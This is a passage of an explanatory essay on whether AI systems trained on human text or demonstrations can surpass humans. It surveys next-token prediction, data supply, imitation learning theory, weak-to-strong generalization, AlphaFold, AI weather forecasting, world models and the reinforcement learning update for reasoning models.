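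Some of the gap arose because tokens often split words in places no reader would. On whole words alone, people came considerably closer to the models. In a second experiment, people estimated how likely each of two candidate tokens was, and they again did worse than a small version of GPT-2. That experiment covered only 120 passages, and some participants found the scoring hard to follow.

GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than a person. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and account for features of the text that don't affect its quality. This is the clearest evidence that a model can be superhuman at prediction without being competent at tasks.

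Oh and Linzen reached a similar conclusion by studying reading. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word is. Until about 2022, the models that predicted text better also matched people's reading times better. After that the relationship reversed, because the newer models predicted many words far better than readers did.

They attribute this mainly to memory. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born will not expect the word "Tupelo", but a model trained on text containing that fact will predict it. Models also have access to every earlier word of a long text, so they can predict the return of a minor character in a Russian novel whom readers have forgotten. The evidence is partly correlational but consistent. Larger models predict proper names much better than people do, and models trained on less text match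 human readers better.

So training on human text does take a system past individual people, on ordinary prose as well as on lists of primes. But remembering more than any reader is different from reasoning better than one. According to *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), a model can be superhuman at guessing the next word and still plan badly. The comparison is also between one model and one reader at a time. One reply to Yudkowsky suggested that if every person on Earth studied the writings of one other person and predicted only that person's words, humanity would probably beat GPT-4. Next-word scores therefore show that models can do better than a single person working alone, but they don't answer the harder question of whether models can add to what humanity knows.

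### Running out of human text

A separate argument concerns the supply of text. A shortage of good text would slow the improvement of language models whether or not prediction has a ceiling, but it would not determine the level at which they stopped improving.

The best-known estimate comes from the research group Epoch. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected language models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. They started from about 250 billion pages in Google's index, with roughly 7,000 bytes of text on each and four bytes to a token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated that the index held 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text was good enough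 to train on, but that training on the same text several times could be worth up to five times as much data.

The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives about 330 trillion, which is why the median forecast for running out of text was 2028. According to PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*, the original 2022 forecast was that high-quality text would run out by 2026, and better use of existing data was one reason for the later date.

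The same trend would put the largest training sets of 2026 at nearly 60 trillion tokens. Published figures are much lower. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports 17 trillion, drawn from a mix for which other models generated more than 8 trillion. The leading laboratories don't publish their totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the trend has held. In the podcast interview *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025), Sebastian Bourgeaud, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini 3, discusses a move from an era of "infinite data" to one in which data is limited.

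Raw totals also overstate the amount of distinct text. According to *InfoLaw* (2026), removing near-duplicates cut 15 trillion English tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, to 3.7 trillion. New pages have become a less reliable source of human writing, too. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 per cent of the pages such archives can collect contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 11.6 per cent on the most widely linked sites and 27.5 per cent on the least linked.

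Developers have made up for some of this by choosing text more carefully. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. They tested only small models on fairly easy questions, and they suspect large models gain less from careful selection. They did not test whether text written by models can extend the supply. If it can't, they expect progress in pretraining to stall.

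The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes partial success in replacing human text with text that models generate. Models have learned from millions of their own chains of reasoning where a program could check each step, but in creative writing or strategic planning, where checking is hard, errors may build up from one generation of models to the next. Video is plentiful, though a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. Laboratories are also paying for more human data. Will Depue argues in *A Stargate for Data* (2026) that the laboratories' models have been so alike because they trained on much the same internet, and he expects them to diverge as each company collects material that its rivals don't have.

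## 2010 to 2026: when imitators outperform the people they imitate

A model trained on more human text can copy the writers more closely. Researchers first worked out how much worse an imitator can do at a task than its teacher, and later found conditions under which the imitator outperforms the teacher.

### How small errors grow

If a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a careful driver, most of its examples show the middle of the lane, because the driver stayed there. If the program drifts towards the verge, it has few examples to guide it, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further. Researchers call this compounding error.

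Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose the imitator departs from its teacher on a fraction ε of steps, measured in the situations the teacher meets. The task has T steps, and each can cost at most 1. Then

cost of the imitator ≤ cost of the teacher + T²ε

A program with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of making at least one error in 100 steps. If it recovered immediately from every error, it would lose one step in the 100 on average. If it never recovered, it would lose every step from its first error onwards, about 37 on average. Over ten steps, a program that never recovered would lose only about half a step on average, so making the task ten times as long makes the loss about seventy times as large.

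*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner drives, and the teacher then states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. The learner is retrained on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. If the teacher could recover from any single mistake with an added penalty of at most u, the learner's extra penalty over the whole task is at most uTε, where T is the length of the task and ε now measures errors in the situations the learner itself meets. The bound therefore grows in proportion to the length of the task. DAgger is halfway between imitation and learning from experience, because the learner's own actions determine which situations it learns from, but a person still supplies the correct actions.

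The quadratic growth depends partly on how the program learns. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed the logarithmic loss, which developers use for language models. They assumed that the program follows one rule throughout the task and can represent the teacher exactly, and that the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation. Under those conditions, a task ten times as long needs about ten times as many demonstrations, rather than a hundred. Without further assumptions, asking the teacher for corrections can't improve on that. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their imitators fell no further behind as the task got longer, when they put the total reward on a common scale. If the teacher's choices vary, as a writer's do, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

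All of these results limit how far an imitator can fall below its teacher. None of them prevents it from doing better.

### Majority votes

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved when a model can transcend its sources, which they defined as scoring higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data. Their first theorem shows that if every expert is equally likely to supply each answer, a perfect imitator that samples from what it has learned never beats the best expert, because its expected score is the average of theirs. If five players find the best move 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent of the time, the imitator finds it 40 per cent of the time.

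But developers can change the probabilities a model samples from. They usually set a temperature τ, which raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near 0 the model almost always picks the most likely answer. Zhang and colleagues proved that sampling at low enough temperatures beats the best expert if and only if always picking the most likely answer does.

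Two invented chess positions, each with five possible moves, illustrate when imitators outperform the people they imitate. In the first, people choose the best move 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent. In the second, 45 per cent of people choose a tempting mistake, 30 per cent choose the best move, and the rest are split equally among the other three moves.

| Temperature | Best move chosen, scattered errors | Best move chosen, shared mistake |
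|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 16% |
| Always the likeliest move | 100% | 0% |

At low temperature, the model plays the move that is most common among the players it imitates. In the first position, most players miss the right move, but they make different mistakes, so the right move is still the most common and the model plays it. In the second, the players agree on the same wrong move, so the model plays it every time.

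Similarly, in the call centre, a program that imitates the operators' logged choices and always picks the most likely desk sends every broadband call to billing. It solves 60 in 100, compared with the operators' 58. It outperforms them by removing the variation in their choices, but it never uses the cancellations desk, which does better.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training ChessFormer, a network with 50 million weights, on human games from the website Lichess. They started with about a billion games and, for each version, kept only those by players up to a chosen rating. The network received the games as text, with no board, rules or ratings, and learned to predict the next character. They then rated each version by its results in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths. If ChessFormer failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost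 the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the versions trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, although Zhang and colleagues put the first at about 1450 elsewhere in the paper. A player rated 500 points above an opponent would expect to score about 95 per cent of the points, so the improvement is large, but 1500 is far below master level.

Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions. In the 1000 version's games, it raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits with weak players who mostly make reasonable moves but each blunder in different places.

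The version trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, while a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Consistent with this, stronger players' moves varied less in positions that came up more than a hundred times, but those positions come mostly from the opening and the endgame, so the evidence is limited. Alternatively, a network of this size that is not given the board position may be unable to play above about 1500, whatever its training data.

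Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Pooling what specialists know

The negative theorem assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. In practice, lawyers write more about law than doctors do. Suppose a lawyer is right about 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of medical ones, and a doctor the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, each scores 60 per cent. If the lawyer wrote 90 per cent of the legal text and the doctor 90 per cent of the medical text, a perfect imitator would score 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30, or 84 per cent, without a change in temperature. If both had written equally often about each subject, the imitator would score 60 per cent.

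Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection and prove that, with two experts, it can happen only if each writes more, on balance, about the subjects they know better. They tested it on a large set of facts about people and places, invented so that no model could have seen them before. They had simulated experts write paragraphs about these facts, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the results. With enough experts, the model answered almost perfectly, even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts. Its accuracy improved as the experts kept more strictly to what they knew.

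In a separate test, every expert wrote about everything, and each got a random 80 per cent of the facts wrong. A model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80 per cent right at low temperature, because on any one fact about 20 experts agreed on the truth while the other 80 gave varying wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model was about as inaccurate as a single expert.

The hardest questions required facts from two experts. For example, one expert might know where a person was born, and only another might know who governs that town. A larger model that had learned the individual facts almost perfectly answered 34 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut based on which facts tend to appear together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 per cent correctly.

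None of the experts could have answered those questions, so here an imitator did go beyond all its sources. The gain is modest because each answer follows from two facts that people had already written down, but much research also consists of connecting results from separate fields. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

### Students of a weaker teacher

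Even a single teacher's errors can cancel out if they are random. Suppose a teacher labelling pictures in ten categories gives the right label 28 per cent of the time and each wrong label 8 per cent. A student that learns these frequencies and always picks the most likely label is right every time. Zhang and colleagues proved this for any teacher who mixes correct answers with random ones.

Real teachers tend to make their errors on difficult cases, and to make the same error on similar cases, so a student can learn the errors along with everything else. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this harder case at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained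 a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. Their measure was

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75, and the student trained on correct answers 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. Students recovered close to none of the gap on chess puzzles with the smallest teachers, and usually about 10 per cent when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

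Students did better than their teachers because they copied them incompletely. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited labels from its teacher should copy it perfectly and do no better. In practice, large students often improved at first, then got worse as they began to pick up the teacher's mistakes, even before they had seen all the labels once. Larger students agreed with those mistakes less often than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the loss that strengthened the student's confident answers, even when they contradicted the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25 per cent to nearly 80.

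Later theory has clarified when this happens. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises earlier findings that the student gains when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, and that the gain grows with the misfit between the two. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) bounds the student's error in terms of the teacher's quality and warns against training too long on weak labels. The student may not need to be the larger model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a student and teacher of the same kind, where the student sees too few labels to reproduce the teacher exactly. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) found that in one idealised type of network, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so that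 cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. It found no improvement in other conditions.

These experiments are weaker evidence about human limits than the headline result suggests. GPT-4 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text by people who could answer such questions far better than GPT-2, and the weak labels mainly helped it use that knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as eliciting latent knowledge rather than adding new capabilities. The student outperformed its immediate teacher, but not the people whose writing it had learned from. Burns and colleagues cite this as a reason their results may be too optimistic about superhuman models. But they found a similar gain in image recognition, where the student had learned from unlabelled pictures before an older, weaker program supervised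 it.

In a follow-up, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with four billion to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude agents, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about 18,000 dollars, found a method that recovered 0.97. That method also worked on checking mathematics and code, but another of the agents' methods failed on code, and a third brought no significant gain when the researchers tried it on a production model.

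The student in that experiment never trained on correct answers, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, so they learned by trial and error which training methods worked. The 0.97 result therefore came from imitating a weak teacher combined with a search guided by a true score. Advocates of learning from experience say imitation lacks this kind of search.

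### Robots and their demonstrations

Robots often learn from people who steer them by remote control. Remote control is awkward, so the recorded movements are slower and clumsier than those the same people make with their own hands. A robot can therefore outperform its demonstrations without outperforming people.

The simplest gain is in speed. Oh, Domae and Yagi (2026), in *EgoSpeedUp*, recorded people doing a task by hand, measured how fast they went through each phase, and adjusted the timing of the robot demonstrations to match. On two real tasks, robots trained on the adjusted demonstrations succeeded 25 percentage points more often and took 36.5 per cent less time when they succeeded. In *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026), a training method called DATS reduced a three-armed robot's average time over six tasks from 83.1 seconds to 47.8, with about the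 same number of successes (129 in 150 attempts, against 126).

Imitators can also fail when they work faster than usual. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) compares an expert with several programs that learned from it. The best of them matched the expert at normal speed but fell 31 percentage points behind at twice that speed, although the demonstrations included that speed. At 2.25 times normal speed, just beyond the demonstrated range, it was 44 points behind. Asking the expert for corrections doesn't guarantee success either. A program trained this way, with DAgger, succeeded in at most 3 per cent of attempts at any speed.

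Song, Mittal and Jain (2026), in *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate*, chose three tasks that people could hardly demonstrate: carrying a plate of eight round tomatoes, passing a marker from one robot hand to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass. Operators succeeded in at most one of ten attempts at each task, but they could easily say what went wrong, for instance that the plate tilted too far. Song and colleagues had a coding agent turn such failures into guardrails, short programs that adjust a command before it reaches the robot. After each round of attempts, the agent studied the recordings and revised its code. In one round of the marker task, the robot stood the marker upright but knocked it over on release in nine of ten attempts. The agent added a phase in which the hand holds still while the fingers open, then withdraws straight up.

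With the final guardrails, operators succeeded in 70 to 90 per cent of attempts. Robots that learned from the recordings, with the same guardrails active, succeeded in 60 to 70 per cent. The robots could therefore do what no operator could do reliably unaided, but they did not outperform operators who had the guardrails. The main improvement came before any imitation, when the agent tested guardrails and revised them based on the results. Including failed attempts in the training data also helped, which would be surprising if the robots were only copying successes.

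### Which errors imitation can remove

An imitator can avoid a teacher's error if other evidence in its training data outweighs it. Random mistakes disappear because the right answer is still the most common one. Gaps in one person's knowledge disappear if somebody else has that knowledge and writes about it often enough. Imitation therefore doesn't limit a system to the ability of the best individual in its data.

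An imitator keeps the errors that most people share, and more data from the same people only strengthens them. A low-temperature imitator of the backgammon experts would have played their inferior opening move even more consistently than they did. AlphaGo's network trained on human moves had the same weakness in principle, since it could only learn which moves people favoured.

A language model can sometimes learn from text that a minority is right. When most doctors reject a belief that most of the public holds, for example, the model can learn to answer as the doctors would. But when a whole profession is mistaken, the first person to question the mistake looks, in the text, much like everyone who has questioned the profession and been wrong. Telling them apart takes a measurement, a test or the result of a game. The reinforcement learning that developers now apply to language models uses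 a check of this kind.

In their survey, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe another way round the problem, inverse reinforcement learning. The program works out from an expert's behaviour what the expert was trying to achieve, then practises towards that goal. From the call-centre log it might infer that the operators want to solve the customer's problem, and then find by trying that cancellations does this best. That could correct a mistake that every operator makes, but the program would learn the correction from its own attempts, not from the log.

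Imitation is weakest when nobody has done the right thing. If no call-centre operator ever asked the right question, a perfect imitator of those operators gives that question a probability of zero. Lowering the temperature doesn't change this, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

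## 2018 to 2026: records of human behaviour versus records of the world

Imitating people preserves the errors most of them share, because the training target is what people did. Those errors don't enter the data if the target is what happened in the world.

A program that forecasts where hurricanes will come ashore could learn either from forecasters' past predictions or from where the storms landed. In an invented example, forecasters as a group place landfall 40 kilometres too far west. Individual forecasts typically differ from the group's average by about 60 kilometres, and landfall varies by about 50 kilometres in ways nobody could predict from the available measurements. These errors are independent, so one forecaster's typical error is √(40² + 60² + 50²), or about 88 kilometres.

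| Source of the forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One forecaster | 88 km |
| Program trained on past forecasts | 64 km |
| Program trained on past landfalls | 50 km |

The program trained on forecasts averages out the differences between forecasters but keeps their westward bias. The program trained on landfalls has neither problem.

The argument that human text sets a ceiling started from the formula H(p) + D(p‖q), where p stood for people's probabilities. When a program predicts storm landfalls, p stands for how often storms go to each place. A perfectly trained program would then reproduce what storms do, as far as anyone could infer it from the same inputs, and human skill does not appear in the formula. The program still can't learn patterns that the records miss or blur.

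### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one protein's shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take months or years. By 2020 biologists had deposited about 170,000 measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from this archive to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It also receives related sequences from other species. When two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often comes with a compensating mutation at the other, so paired mutations are evidence of which parts lie close together. Training reduces the distance between the predicted and measured positions of the atoms. It uses these measurements as targets instead of biologists' guesses, which would be poor if based only on reading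 the sequence.

Every two years, researchers hold a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The first AlphaFold came top in 2018. John Jumper and colleagues reported in 2021 that the second version's typical error along the protein's backbone in the 2020 competition was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's error was 2.8 ångströms.

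AlphaFold received no reward and took no actions, although Ma and Narayanan list protein structure prediction among the successes of reinforcement learning. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence against one version of the necessity claim, that superhuman ability of any kind requires the learner's own experience. An advocate of experience can answer that biologists had already done the experiments over about fifty years, and that a system in a field without such an archive would have to do its own. AlphaFold also depends on how much data biologists have collected, and its accuracy drops substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known related sequences.

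### Weather and hurricanes

Conventional weather forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve equations for air, heat and moisture on a grid. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, instead learned from decades of records to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It forecasts up to ten days ahead by feeding each prediction back in as input. It beat the European weather centre's main model on about 90 per cent of 1,380 measures.

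A later model also forecasts hurricanes. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), it trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and an archive of nearly 5,000 past storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that had previously taken about a decade. Its grid squares are 28 kilometres wide, about 100 times coarser than those of traditional models, and its developers can't yet fully explain how it forecasts so well at that resolution.

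The model has also predicted storms' paths better than human experts during live seasons. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that, up to 6 September 2026, the model's path errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the US National Hurricane Center's at five days. The two were about level on storm strength, where a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. Part of the gap on paths arises because the centre gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady for officials planning evacuations. But its forecasters also had the model's output to work from. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that in October conventional models first showed Hurricane Isaias heading towards south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's showed it from the start heading towards the western Florida Panhandle,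 where it landed.

These records also reflect human influence. Weather models usually train on analyses, which are reconstructions that use a physics model to fill the gaps between measurements. *WeatherNext 3*, which describes a newer DeepMind model, points out that forecasts inherit any bias in the analysis, much as an imitator inherits its teachers' shared mistakes. The model also trains on weather station readings and satellite estimates of rainfall. At stations it had not trained on, its errors were significantly smaller than those of other global models.

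### Experiments reported in text

Text contains records of both human behaviour and the world, since a scientific paper reports what the researchers decided to do and what happened when they did it. When a language model learns to predict results sections, the text it predicts depends partly on how the world behaves, although researchers choose which results to publish.

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested how much models learn this way. Their test, BrainBench, has 200 cases written by neuroscientists, each pairing a 2023 journal abstract with an altered version that has the same background and methods but a different result, such as an increase instead of a decrease. A model's answer was the version it predicted better, measured by the same kind of loss it minimised in training. The models averaged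 81.4 per cent, against 63.4 for 171 human participants, most of them doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers or academic staff. Counting only answers from the people who rated themselves most expert on each case raised the human score to 66.2.

Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the papers or spotted awkward edits. Models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the background and methods too. A small model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, without the test abstracts, also outperformed the experts. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text in reverse order did well on the same test, which suggests they rely more on general patterns in the literature than on reading as people do.

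Choosing between two results is much easier than predicting one. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025, some of which ask for a number or an explanation. Models answered between 14 and 26 per cent correctly and human experts about 20 per cent. The experts were far better than the models at judging when a prediction was possible. They were right about 5 per cent of the time on questions they thought unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80 per cent on those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time however predictable they judged a question to be. On BrainBench, however, models were more accurate when they were more confident.

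Newer models with more tools still make large errors. For *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), Tu, Liu and colleagues gave twelve models up to eight hours, a processor for simulations and web access, and asked them to rank experimental conditions by outcome, such as the yield of a chemical reaction. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. The best average on 100 tasks from published papers was 0.478, but Tu and colleagues had chosen many of these tasks partly for their difficulty, which probably lowered the scores. They did not use model scores to choose the 16 tasks from unpublished experiments. All but one of the thirteen set-ups they tested did significantly better than chance on those 16, so the models can predict results that nobody has written about.

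The models' rankings correlated at 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, and training on more of the same literature is unlikely to remove them. One model ran nearly five times as long at its highest reasoning setting without scoring better.

Some experiments blur the line between the two kinds of data because they measure human behaviour. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments, and the simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, finds GPT-4 about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, though it consistently overestimated effect sizes. Records of what people did are records of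 the world when the question is how people behave, so a forecaster can learn from them without adopting anyone's mistaken theory of human nature.

### What records leave out

Forecasting a hurricane doesn't change it, and predicting a protein's structure doesn't change how the protein folds, so a program for either task only has to predict. A program that chooses actions has to estimate the effects of each possible action, and records of past choices can make those estimates wrong.

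In the call-centre log, the cancellations desk solved 80 per cent of the calls it received. Suppose operators sent it only the easiest tenth of calls, and it would solve just half of the rest. Sending it every call would then solve 53 per cent, less than the 58 per cent solved when operators chose the desk. Statisticians write the rate in the log as P(solved | cancellations) and the rate after a change of policy as P(solved | do(cancellations)). The two are equal if operators choose desks at random, but in general we can't tell from the log alone whether they did.

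Ma and Narayanan conclude that understanding causes requires interaction, because a program that only predicts symbols can't generalise beyond its training. That is too strong, since a language model's training text includes many papers that report experiments, and the model can learn from them what an action caused without taking the action itself. But the papers cover only actions that someone tried and outcomes that someone chose to measure.

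Gaps in measurement affect even weather models. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026), Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues report that AI models persistently tend to underestimate storm strength. The strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and the coarse analyses used for training smooth that ring out. Lowry reports that the European centre's AI model had been worse at forecasting strength than assuming the historical average, and that a correction cut its error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms.

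### LeCun's world models

LeCun thinks machines can learn most of what they need by observation, but that language models are trained on the wrong data. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he argued for training world models on images, video, audio and scientific data. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on what comes after LLMs* summarises his argument that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or represent the messy physical world. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that writing out reasoning step by step is an inefficient substitute for simulating events internally.

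His proposed design is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste computation on details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead uses one network to turn the visible part of a video into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a hidden part. A third network predicts the second list from the first, and training reduces the prediction error. The error would also be small if the networks produced the same list for every video, so developers have to prevent this, for example by making the second network a slowly updated copy of the first.

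Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* cites V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, as a technical example of LeCun's approach. Its developers at Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a version that predicts the effects of a robot's movements. To move a cup, the robot receives a picture of the goal. It uses the model to simulate many sequences of movements, performs the first step of the one that ends closest to the goal, then looks again and replans. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, it picked up and placed objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts, without any reward or practice there.

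Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that work from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the training method but showed that current world models remain brittle. A change of lighting or an object lighter than expected can disrupt them. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model, developed with LeCun, that adjusts to such differences while it plans. In a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero released in late October 2026, a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne...* (2026). A better picture could make planning easier, but it is not itself evidence of better planning.

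Sutton also rejects language models as a foundation, arguing that they predict what people would say and not what will happen. He wants to replace them with an agent that learns from its own actions and rewards throughout its life, whereas LeCun wants a system that learns mostly by prediction, with little use of reward, and then plans with what it has learned. V-JEPA 2 was trained on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. People steered the robots in those recordings, so none of the data was the system's own experience in Sutton's sense. Its success with cups and boxes supports LeCun's approach for short physical tasks. It provides little evidence about work that takes days, where an agent's mistakes can lead it into situations that nobody recorded.

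Defenders of language models reply that such models already contain world models. Ma and Narayanan cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who recorded a language model's internal activity as it processed place names. A linear formula could recover the places' latitude and longitude from that activity, even for names not used to fit the formula. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Kenneth Li and colleagues had already tested for such use in a small network trained only on lists of Othello moves. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the network's predicted moves changed to match.

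In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested LeCun's criticism more directly, by checking whether language models can predict the results of actions they propose. They had models suggest 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five models to predict how each change would affect the program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82 per cent of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the effects. All five underestimated the largest effects. Language models can therefore predict some consequences of their own actions, at least in a field that their training text covers heavily, but an engineer would still need to run the experiments to find the best changes.

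## 2024 to 2025: reinforcement learning added to language models

A language model can learn from its own attempts at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as solving equations or writing programs. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was one of the first large models to learn reasoning this way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of its method a few months later. Both companies started with a network already trained to predict a very large amount of human text. Researchers still disagree about whether the extra training gives the network new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

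### The update, step by step

In each round, the model writes a group of answers to one question, a program marks them, and training changes the model's weights θ by

Δθ = α · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x)

Here yᵢ is one of G answers to question x, π(yᵢ | x) is the model's probability of writing that answer, and α is the learning rate. The gradient ∇log π is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. Imitation learning uses the same gradient for every example it copies. Reinforcement learning multiplies it by Aᵢ, the advantage, which sets how hard training pushes towards an answer or away from it:

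Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

The reward rᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the group's average reward, and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without r̄ as a baseline, a right answer would count equally in the update whether the model always solves the question or rarely does. Subtracting the baseline also makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

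In an invented example, a model has three methods for solving an algebra problem, and only substitution works. The example assumes one adjustable weight per method and a learning rate of 1. The model writes 16 answers and gets four right, so the mean reward r̄ is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is 0.43.

| Method | Probability before | Answers out of 16 | Advantage of each | Probability after (rounded) |
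|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution (right) | 25% | 4 | +1.73 | 39% |
| Guessing from a pattern (wrong) | 50% | 8 | −0.58 | 38% |
| Expanding every term (wrong) | 25% | 4 | −0.58 | 22% |

If six of the next 16 answers use substitution, its probability rises again, to about 58 per cent. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so training also reinforces any false start that came before a correct solution. A method the model uses once in a thousand answers will appear in fewer than 2 per cent of groups of 16, so training can seldom reward it.

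### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model needs human examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning. They started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had only been pretrained, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on good answers. They instructed the model to reason before answering, without saying how to reason, and rewarded it for getting the final answer right and for following the format.

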